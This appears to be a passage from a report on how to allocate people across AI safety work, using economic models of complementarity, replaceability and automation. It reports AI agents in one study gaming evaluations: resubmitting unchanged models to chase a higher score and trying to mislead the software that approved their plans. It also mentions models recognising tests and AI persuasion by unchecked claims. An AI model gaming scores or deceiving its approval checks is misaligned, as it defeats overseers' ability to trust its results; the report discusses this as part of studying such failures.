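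Good writers can learn this much without becoming researchers. A field-builder recommended that a skilled writer with no technical background start with an introductory course that has two or three hours of core reading a week. He or she also suggested joining the editors of a public collection of questions and answers about AI safety, where newcomers can write from the start while learning the technical basics. In a separate guide, a self-described non-expert estimated that the introductory study takes 20 to 150 hours and suggested summarising a few papers next. Summarising a paper soon reveals what the writer has not understood, especially if one of its authors checks the draft.

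Simplified teaching may leave gaps, however. An organiser who ran about eight retreats for some 60 people in 2022 and 2023 got a good idea of what at least half of them knew, and judged that only two clearly understood the ten or so most important ideas in alignment. The organiser partly blamed introductory courses that teach a diluted version of the subject. A writer who has taken only such a course may explain the diluted version clearly, but neither the writer nor the readers will know what is missing.

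## How the different contributions combine

Different kinds of work can be *complementary*, meaning that one is worth more when there is more of another. If a writer saves a researcher 74 hours, the benefit depends on what the researcher does with that time. The writer would be useless to a field with no researchers, and research that nobody explains may never reach the companies that could apply it. The value of adding one more person with an ability therefore depends on more than how rare that ability is. An organisation with twelve brilliant theorists and nobody to run the payroll may gain more from a bookkeeper than from a thirteenth theorist, even though bookkeepers are far more common.

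### A formula for researchers and coordinators

Suppose the field has R researchers and C coordinators, meaning people who run programmes, projects and organisations. If all of them are of average effectiveness, a simple formula for their total results is

Y = R^a × C^(1−a)

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly results depend on the number of researchers. When a is 0.5, 10% more researchers raise total results by about 5%, and by about 9% when a is 0.9. If there are no researchers or no coordinators, the field produces nothing.

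One more researcher adds about a × Y/R, and one more coordinator adds about (1−a) × Y/C. Dividing the second amount by the first gives the value of a coordinator measured in researchers:

((1−a)/a) × (R/C)

The head counts from the start of the report lead to very different results. The table rounds the estimate by Topaz et al., the 2025 count of technical and non-technical staff, and the same count roughly converted into researchers and others.

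| Researchers | Coordinators | Value of a coordinator at a = 0.5 | Value at a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 300 | 10 researchers | 1.1 researchers |
| 730 | 380 | 1.9 researchers | 0.2 researchers |
| 600 | 500 | 1.2 researchers | 0.1 researchers |

The answer depends on *a* and on the ratio of researchers to coordinators, and nobody has measured either well. The top left figure implies that most newcomers should be urged to become coordinators, and the bottom right that they should be urged to do research.

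The formula gives a way to guess at a. Researchers and coordinators are equally valuable when coordinators make up a share 1−a of the workforce, so if both cost the same to employ, that share is best. At a = 0.5, half the field should be coordinators, which seems a lot. Many of the people MATS interviewed in 2024 wanted something like fifty iterators, ten amplifiers and one or two connectors, which makes amplifiers about 16% of their ideal staff. Treating amplifiers as coordinators gives an a of about 0.84. A coordinator would then be worth 1.9 researchers in the first row of the table and 0.2 in the last. But these answers cover only research teams and leave out accountants, fellowship staff and grantmakers, so the best share of coordinators for the whole field is probably higher and a probably lower.

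If an average coordinator is worth ten average researchers, a researcher must be ten times as productive as the average to match that coordinator. Few researchers could be that productive. If researchers' output is lognormal with σ = 1, about one in 400 is that productive, or eight people out of 3,000. With σ = 2, it is about one in 64, or 47 people. But an employer has to identify them beforehand. If the employer's predictions correlate 0.5 with log output at σ = 2, the employer would expect only about eight of the 3,000 to produce at least ten times the average.

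Coordinators also vary in effectiveness. If the average coordinator is worth ten researchers, one who is half as effective is worth five, and one who sends people to the wrong projects may do harm. Careful hiring therefore matters even if the average coordinator is very valuable.

The formula also fixes how easily one kind of worker can stand in for the other. To study voluntary contributions to shared goods, Cornes and Hartley (2006) used a more flexible type of formula. For two groups of workers it can take the form

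Y = (a × R^ρ + (1−a) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, researchers and coordinators are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls, they become harder to substitute, and as ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches the simpler one above. One more coordinator is worth ((1−a)/a) × (R/C)^(1−ρ) researchers. With ten researchers for every coordinator and a = 0.5, that is one researcher at ρ = 1, about three at ρ = 0.5, ten at ρ = 0 and a hundred at ρ = −1.

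Researchers can do some coordination themselves, such as booking rooms and writing grant applications, which suggests that ρ is above 0. But they often do it badly and it takes time from their research, so ρ is probably not very high. A coordinator without technical training cannot replace a researcher at all. The formula doesn't capture this difference because it treats substitution as equally easy in both directions.

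### When the best result counts and when the weakest part decides

Both formulas add up researchers' contributions, so ten average researchers always equal one who is ten times as good. This is plainly wrong in some kinds of work. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a shared good are not always additive. Only the largest contribution matters under a best-shot rule, and only the smallest matters under a weakest-link rule.

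The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses a city's walls to explain the different ways contributions can combine. If several walls surround the city, one inside another, only the highest matters. If a single wall of uneven height surrounds it, the city is only as safe as the wall's lowest point. Often the builders' efforts add up, as when everyone piles stones on the same wall.

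A discovery that others can copy follows the best-shot rule. Suppose the best published method for finding hidden goals in AI models catches 90% of them, and any company can use it. A researcher who invents a method that catches 85% adds nothing, unless it catches goals that the other method misses. A researcher who invents a method that catches 95% allows every company to find more of them.

Exceptional people matter most in this kind of work, but large numbers of competent people can sometimes make up for a lack of them. Suppose an exceptional researcher has a 20% chance of making a certain discovery and a competent one has a 0.1% chance. About 220 competent researchers working on unrelated ideas would together have the same chance as the exceptional one. But no number of them will be enough if the discovery is beyond them, which is the case people have in mind when they say that a thousand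 competent researchers cannot replace one Newton.

Kremer's O-ring theory is about work in which every part has to go right. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, defines a worker's skill q as the share of a product's full value that survives, on average, after the worker has done one task. A worker with a q of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%, or might always take 5% off its value. Leaving out equipment, the expected output of a process with n tasks is

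n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is the output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. Kremer assumes that a firm cannot make up for low quality with quantity. Two mediocre chefs, for example, do not equal one good chef.

Suppose four people are responsible for stopping the release of a dangerous model. One designs the test, one runs it, one reads the results and one decides whether to release the model. The first three each do their job properly 99% of the time, but the fourth gives in to commercial pressure half the time. The process works only if all four do their jobs, which happens about 49% of the time. A more brilliant test designer who never failed would raise this by only half a percentage point, while a more reliable manager who resisted the pressure 60% of the time would raise it by almost ten points.

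In the O-ring theory, every worker's skill affects the product, so the theory does not strictly follow the weakest-link rule. Exceptional people can therefore still make a difference, and they achieve most when their colleagues are also good. For example, two projects might have two tasks each and share four workers, two with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.6. If the strong workers share one project and the weak workers the other, the projects succeed 81% and 36% of the time. If each project gets one strong and one weak worker, each succeeds 54% of the time. Keeping the strong workers together produces more successes on average, 1.17 instead of 1.08, and Kremer shows that competition between firms leads to this arrangement.

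Whether AI safety should also gather its strongest workers in one laboratory depends on how many projects have to succeed. If one success is enough, as with a discovery, putting the strong workers together raises the chance of getting it from 79% to 88%. If both projects have to succeed, as when two companies must each keep a dangerous model under control, the chance is 29% either way, because the same four numbers are multiplied together.

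Kremer also considers work done in stages. One of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if the result was good enough. The best workers should take the last stages, since a mistake there wastes all the earlier work. However, this assumes that people notice earlier mistakes before they continue. In evaluation design, a bad definition of the property being evaluated can go unnoticed until the end, so the first stage may need the strongest person as much as the last does.

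### Which parts of AI safety resemble which

Technical breakthroughs fit the best-shot rule most closely. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a system behaves, and methods that make systems more robust. It suggests concentrating resources on such key technical problems while making sure everyone can use the solutions. Yudkowsky's imagined textbook from the future would be an extreme case of such a breakthrough.

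This view of research also explains why poor papers need not do much harm, because people in most sciences eventually drop the bad ideas and keep the good ones. But that can take decades, and a bad paper can do a lot of damage in the meantime. Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking a vaccine to autism frightened parents long after other scientists had refuted it. A false proof that a dangerous AI system is safe could be worse, since a company might act on it before anyone found the error. The best-shot rule may therefore apply to finding new safety methods, but deciding which ones to trust depends on many people checking them carefully.

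The number of developers is the strongest argument for the weakest-link view. Blomquist and colleagues compare unsafe AI development with an outbreak of disease, which can start in one country and spread to all the others. They conclude that every place where people develop or use AI needs basic safety skills and monitoring. If each developer has a 5% chance of being dangerously careless, the chance that none is careless is 77% with five developers and 36% with twenty. In Varian's model, a system that depends on its weakest link also becomes less reliable as more people join. He modelled how much effort people choose to make, not how able they are, but a larger group is also more likely to include somebody incompetent.

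In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, Casper argues that if humanity survives highly transformative AI, either one coalition will control the technology worldwide or it will spread to many developers. He thinks control by one coalition is unlikely. In the discussion below his post, one participant warned that without a technical solution, people will eventually learn to build ever more powerful systems that do not care whether humans live or die. The reply was that people are probably good enough at alignment already, and that the danger comes mainly from those who ignore the best available practice. If the warning is right, even careful developers would cause a disaster, so finding the technical solution is the priority. If the reply is right, the field needs thousands of competent inspectors, managers and officials more than another theorist.

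Even a perfect safety method helps only if companies use it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists developers' unwillingness to pay a "safety tax", the extra cost of making a system safe, as one way alignment methods can fail. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety methods also make AI more capable, so governments may keep them from rivals. In these cases, persuading people to adopt or share a method matters as much as finding it.

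People also disagree about whether the world needs both good research and good government. *We're all in this together* argues that solving alignment would probably not be enough for a good outcome, because human institutions work too badly. Others think that either one would mostly be enough, since a competent world government could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. Suppose the technical work has a 30% chance of success and the political work, independently, has a 20% chance. If the world needs both, the chance of a good outcome is 6%, but if either is enough, it is 44%.

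The value of political work depends on whether a good outcome requires both technical and political success or only one of them. If technical work has a 30% chance of success, raising the chance of political success by ten percentage points adds three points to the chance of a good outcome when both are necessary, and seven when either is enough. If technical work has only a 5% chance, the same political gain adds half a point in the first case and 9.5 in the second. Two people who are equally pessimistic about alignment research can therefore disagree about whether to go into policy.

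Most plans contain both structures. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* objects to plans that work only if a series of conditions all hold, and gives Google's plan from April 2025 as an example. If a plan depends on five independent conditions, each 80% likely, it has about a 33% chance of working. With three such plans that share no conditions, the chance that at least one works is about 70%. Each plan is like an O-ring process, but the set of plans follows the best-shot rule. Reliable people can carry out a plan's steps, but the plan will still fail if one of its conditions is false. Inventing a plan with different conditions takes the kind of originality that Yudkowsky and Wentworth think is rare.

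If three safety methods each miss 10% of dangerous behaviour and their failures are independent, only 0.1% gets past all three, but if they all fail in the same cases, 10% does. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* argues that extra layers of protection help only when their failures are sufficiently uncorrelated. For example, several methods may fail together if checking an AI system's work is no easier than doing it. A person who notices this shared weakness may contribute more than a team that builds a fourth method with the same flaw.

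In other work, people's contributions add up. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, observe that one careless programmer can make a program insecure, while testing depends on everyone's combined effort. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, but better, programmers. AI companies could similarly have many people read transcripts and look for ways around a model's safeguards, and have a few very careful engineers build the systems that contain the model. The comparison is weaker for tests of hidden goals, because a hundred testers may all fail to think of the behaviour they need to look for.

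*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* models a whole economy in which both effects occur together. A problem with one input can greatly reduce output, but consumers can easily switch between finished products, so the most productive firms have a disproportionate effect on total income. Research can be similar. A paper needs sound code, honest data and a good question, and a failure in any of these can ruin it, but readers can choose the best of several finished papers.

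### Who would otherwise have taken the post

All these calculations compare the field with and without one more person. But someone who takes a job may only be replacing another applicant. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have taken the job and performed most of them, the first surgeon has saved far fewer than a hundred extra lives.

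80,000 Hours once emphasized this argument but gave it less weight by 2015, partly because employers often leave a skilled post empty when the best candidate turns it down. Suppose the best candidate for a post would produce 100 units of useful work a year and the next best would produce 80. If the employer would certainly hire the second candidate otherwise, the first adds 20 units a year by taking the post. If there is a 50% chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, the first adds 60 on average.

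Comparing only the top two candidates can also be misleading when several employers choose from the same pool. Suppose three similar posts go to people who would produce 100, 80 and 60 units, and a fourth candidate, who would produce 40, gets no post. If the best person withdraws, the others move up and the fourth gets a job, so total output falls from 240 to 180. The best person therefore adds 60, the difference between their output and the fourth candidate's, while the third person adds only 20. But if there is no fourth candidate, any withdrawal leaves a post empty, and even the third person adds the full 60.

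An ordinary competent person therefore adds much more by taking a post that would otherwise stay empty than by taking one that many good applicants want. At a research fellowship with 2,200 applicants for 120 places, the weakest person accepted is probably little better than the strongest person rejected, and so adds almost nothing by taking the place. If Topaz et al. are right that generalist posts often attract few or no qualified applicants, nearly all the work an equally capable person does in one may be work that would otherwise not have been done.

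Rejected candidates may also do useful work elsewhere, which would add to the impact of the person hired. In the discussion of *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, one participant says that a research assistant has no effect if someone else would have done the job equally well, but this is true only if the other candidate would otherwise do nothing useful. Suppose the fourth candidate in the earlier example cares about AI safety and, if rejected, spends the year on a different project worth 30 units. The best person now adds 90, because taking the post also frees the fourth candidate for that project. This effect should be strongest in a small field where many applicants share the same aims, provided there is money for their other projects.

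One way to estimate what a hire adds is to ask the employer. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* describes a survey that asked leaders of about 25 organisations linked to effective altruism how much money would make up for losing a typical recent hire, assuming that person could not work for anyone else either. The leaders gave very high figures. Because an organisation that loses someone can look for a replacement, the figures should already allow for replaceability. But the leaders had chosen these people themselves, did not have to pay the sums they named, and had reason to make their staff sound valuable to donors. The essay also suggests that applicants ask the hiring manager how much difference they would make, because a manager who has just compared the top two candidates knows more about this than either of them does.

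### When one person is better at both jobs

An organisation can't always give each job to the person who is best at it, because the best researcher may also be the best manager. Suppose Nadia and Tom are joining an organisation that needs one researcher and one manager. The table shows how much each would add to its yearly results in each job.

| | As researcher | As manager |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 10 | 12 |
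| Tom | 2 | 9 |

Nadia should do the research and Tom should manage, even though Nadia is better than Tom at both jobs and would add more as a manager than as a researcher. Together they add 19 units this way, compared with 14 if they swap. Nadia is eight units better than Tom at research but only three units better at management, so the organisation loses less by giving Tom the management job. Economists call this *comparative advantage*.

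Now suppose Tom would add 8 as a researcher but only 4 as a manager. Nadia's abilities are the same as before, but she should now manage, because that gives a total of 20 instead of 14. To choose between the jobs, she needs to know who would do the other one as well as what she is good at.

The same reasoning applies to the whole field. A researcher who is five times as productive as the average, and would make an average coordinator, should leave research if one more coordinator is worth ten average researchers, despite having a rare talent for research, but should stay if a coordinator is worth only 1.1. The answer also changes as other people switch roles. With 3,000 researchers, 300 coordinators and a = 0.5, one more coordinator is worth ten average researchers. After 300 average researchers have become coordinators, one more is worth only 4.5, so the unusually productive researcher should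 stay in research.

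## How automation changes which abilities are scarce

AI systems now do some of this work, which changes what each kind of person adds. When a machine takes over one step of a job, the remaining steps limit how fast the job gets done, and the abilities they need become scarcer. In the earlier example, a team checks whether a model behaves worse when it detects no monitoring. Suppose the experiment takes 100 hours of people's time, and then an AI agent makes the coding and running ten times as fast.

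| Step | What people do | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Suspect that the model has learned to recognise tests | 5 | 5 |
| Design | Decide what evidence would show this | 10 | 10 |
| Code | Build the test environment and the scorer | 40 | 4 |
| Run | Launch the runs and fix crashes | 20 | 2 |
| Judgement | Decide what the results mean and what to try next | 15 | 15 |
| Write-up | Explain the findings | 10 | 10 |
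| Total | | 100 | 46 |

The whole experiment is only 2.2 times as fast, and it would still take 40 hours if coding and running were instant. By Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Idea, design and judgement now take 65% of the hours, up from 30%.

The gain disappears if people cannot change jobs. Suppose the team has six engineers, who code and run experiments, and four researchers, who do everything else. The engineers can now handle ten times as many experiments, but output stays the same because the researchers can handle no more than before. Hiring a fifth researcher would raise output by a quarter, whereas hiring another engineer would not raise it at all.

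Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint. Human review of what AI agents do is also limited. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person.

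### When a score can replace judgement

Judgement becomes scarcer only if the work still needs it, and easy-to-run experiments can sometimes replace it. The Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) set AI agents to work on ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

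For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. It then posted the result to a forum the other agents could read, and tried again. A method that failed to improve even one of the benchmarks scored zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

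For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. Chen and colleagues then collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 researchers. These researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and could spend up to eight hours developing a method. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

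The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. With four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, it would be about one. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have had better ideas.

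Even so, the agents are cheap. Five of them, at about $4 an hour each, cost at most $960 for 48 hours, not counting the computing power for training. One researcher costs $1,200 for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

Human guidance did not help the agents much either. In 30 further runs, they started from a researcher's idea and did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. This does not show that human ideas are useless, because the agents in both groups had read the same published research. But it suggests that a good first guess is worth little when you can make 150 guesses and see a score for each.

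People still had to choose the failures and check that the benchmarks measured them. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests. The audits described earlier found many faulty benchmarks. These are a greater danger when agents do the research, because an agent that makes hundreds of attempts is more likely to find a method that raises the score without fixing the problem. Chen and colleagues also caught 39 attempts to cheat among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the software that approved its plans. Somebody had to design the checks that caught these attempts, none of which became a reported result.

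### When nobody can score the result

Agents running the same Claude model did much worse on questions with no score to improve. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model usually receives. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented computing power to write a paper on each question. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

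The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, but nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the original authors' early approaches.

The agents made poor decisions about what to do next. In the persona project, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five hours because it had given some basic positive results. In the other project, the agent tried a few ways to detect changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could work. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. They finished with more than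 half of their model budgets unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But the scores were not close to acceptance, and repeating one project with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced most of the same faults. The group plans to test newer models.

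Together, the two studies suggest that current agents have less trouble coming up with ideas than noticing when an idea has failed for an uninteresting reason, such as a test that was too small. An agent can use a benchmark score to detect such failures. Without one, the work needs research taste, which employers already find scarce.

AI may acquire research taste as well. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked various models what to do next. Another model, which could see how each session had ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the AI's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, this does not show that AI has better judgement than researchers. The rise between the two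 models is more informative, although with 129 cases each figure could be off by eight or nine percentage points.

Anthropic also suggests that taste may matter less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This argument is more convincing for research that makes AI more capable than for safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the system they are worried about.

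Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, expect people to misjudge some of these questions without anyone noticing. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py` and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than experimental evidence, but they identify a limit on what hiring can achieve. A field could employ all the best judges and still approve a dangerous system, because those judges share the same blind spots.

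### Who gains most from AI tools

AI tools can widen or narrow the gap between strong and weak workers. In its late-2025 interviews, MATS heard that senior engineers use AI coding tools far more effectively than junior ones. Senior engineers notice when the code is badly designed and tell the AI how to fix it. Juniors often accept it, and somebody has to rewrite it later. These claims are based on interviewees' impressions rather than measurements.

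Controlled experiments have found the opposite for some kinds of work. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT. On average, ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40% and raised quality by 18%, and it narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the AI, it improved the work of below-average consultants by 43% and above-average ones by 17%. But on a problem chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

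Both experiments used early models, so their effect sizes are out of date. The pattern still makes sense if weaker workers gain most when the AI's answer is usually good or its mistakes are easy to see, and stronger workers gain most when someone has to find hidden mistakes.

Suppose a senior engineer writes a program in four hours and a junior one in eight. With AI, either can produce and read a draft in one hour, but a third of the drafts contain a hidden fault. The senior engineer spots the fault and asks for a new draft, which brings the average to 1.5 hours. The junior engineer misses it, and fixing it later takes 12 hours, so the average is five hours. The senior engineer is now 2.7 times as fast as before, and the junior only 1.6 times.

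If an automatic test catches every fault immediately, the junior and senior engineers both need 1.5 hours, which makes the junior engineer 5.3 times as fast as before. Good tests therefore lower the ability that the work requires, as well as preventing errors. An organisation that is short of senior engineers may gain more by having one of them write tests for six juniors than by looking for another senior engineer.

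This works less well for open-ended research, where nobody can write such a test. The people MATS interviewed expected less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, and more for people with research taste who can direct AI systems. That could worsen the shortage of senior researchers, because AI agents would run the experiments that juniors now learn from.

### Persuasion and writing

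AI is already more persuasive than people with rare skill at persuasion, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people over nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes and rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed participants' ratings, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

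| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for them, and could win up to £1,000. The best individual, a coached debater, scored an estimated 9.9. People within each group differed very little after the analysis allowed for chance, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Among the university fundraisers mentioned earlier, the best of 101 callers raised 9% of the money. The two measures are not directly comparable, but raw totals may make persuasive talent look rarer than it is.

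The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. An advocacy group that uses such a system and wants its claims to be true therefore needs people who can check them.

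AI also raised more money. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. But among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders had no detectable effect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

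These participants were paid to have a long conversation, but most people are not, so reaching an audience may matter more to a real campaign than being slightly more convincing. AI can draft a letter to a legislator, but it cannot supply a constituent who can vote or a member of the House of Lords who can question a minister. As persuasive text becomes easy to produce, position and trust are likely to explain more of the difference in how well campaigns do.

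The evidence so far suggests that explaining research still needs skilled people. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the organisers had asked for a more readable version of the agent's paper, but one expert still called it "dense and heavily hedged" and the other couldn't quickly tell what was important. Working out what a confusing result means is a different task from arguing for a known position.

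### Research before coordination

If AI automates research sooner than coordination, people choosing a career now have a reason to prefer coordination. Kairos and Constellation, in their announcement of the Generator Residency, call it "plausible" that safety research will be automated faster than most other work once AI begins to improve very rapidly. They offer no evidence for this, and were recruiting people for work other than safety research at the time.

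Some evidence points that way. Anthropic rates Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% in the spring. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety received about 6% of the computing power for the company's AI research in a sample week in July, but 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out itself. By this measure, safety research was about twice as likely as other AI research to be done by AI. However, these computing figures cover one week at one company, and they compare safety research with other research, not with running a fellowship.

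In the formula for researchers and coordinators, AI makes coordinators more valuable relative to researchers only if it does researchers' work instead of helping them do it. With 3,000 researchers, 300 coordinators and a = 0.5, one more coordinator is worth ten researchers. If AI agents did the work of another 3,000 researchers, one more coordinator would be worth 20. If AI instead made each existing researcher twice as productive, one more coordinator would still be worth ten of those researchers.

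Agents may not need the same coordination as people, since they have no visas, salaries or office leases. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a shared forum and a leaderboard did much of what a research manager would do for a human team. The agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score with the forum, and 17.1% in a single trial without it. Automated research could therefore reduce demand for research managers while increasing demand for people who can persuade a company or a government to use the results.

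Parts of coordination also look easy to automate, such as scheduling, budgets, first drafts of grant reports and the initial screening of applications. Managing a programme looks harder, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested forgot instructions, misjudged how much time they had and stopped work with money left over. Handling a dispute between two directors also requires their trust, which a more capable model would not automatically have.

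The claim would look weaker if AI systems kept failing at open-ended research while organisations found that they needed fewer programme managers, recruiters and grantmakers. It would look stronger if the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers began to accept the agents' work and vacancies for generalists stayed hard to fill. A direct test would be to give agents a coordination task as open-ended as the research questions. For example, an agent could choose fellows from a past round of applications using only what the selectors knew at the time, and experienced mentors could compare its choices with the selectors' choices without knowing which were which.
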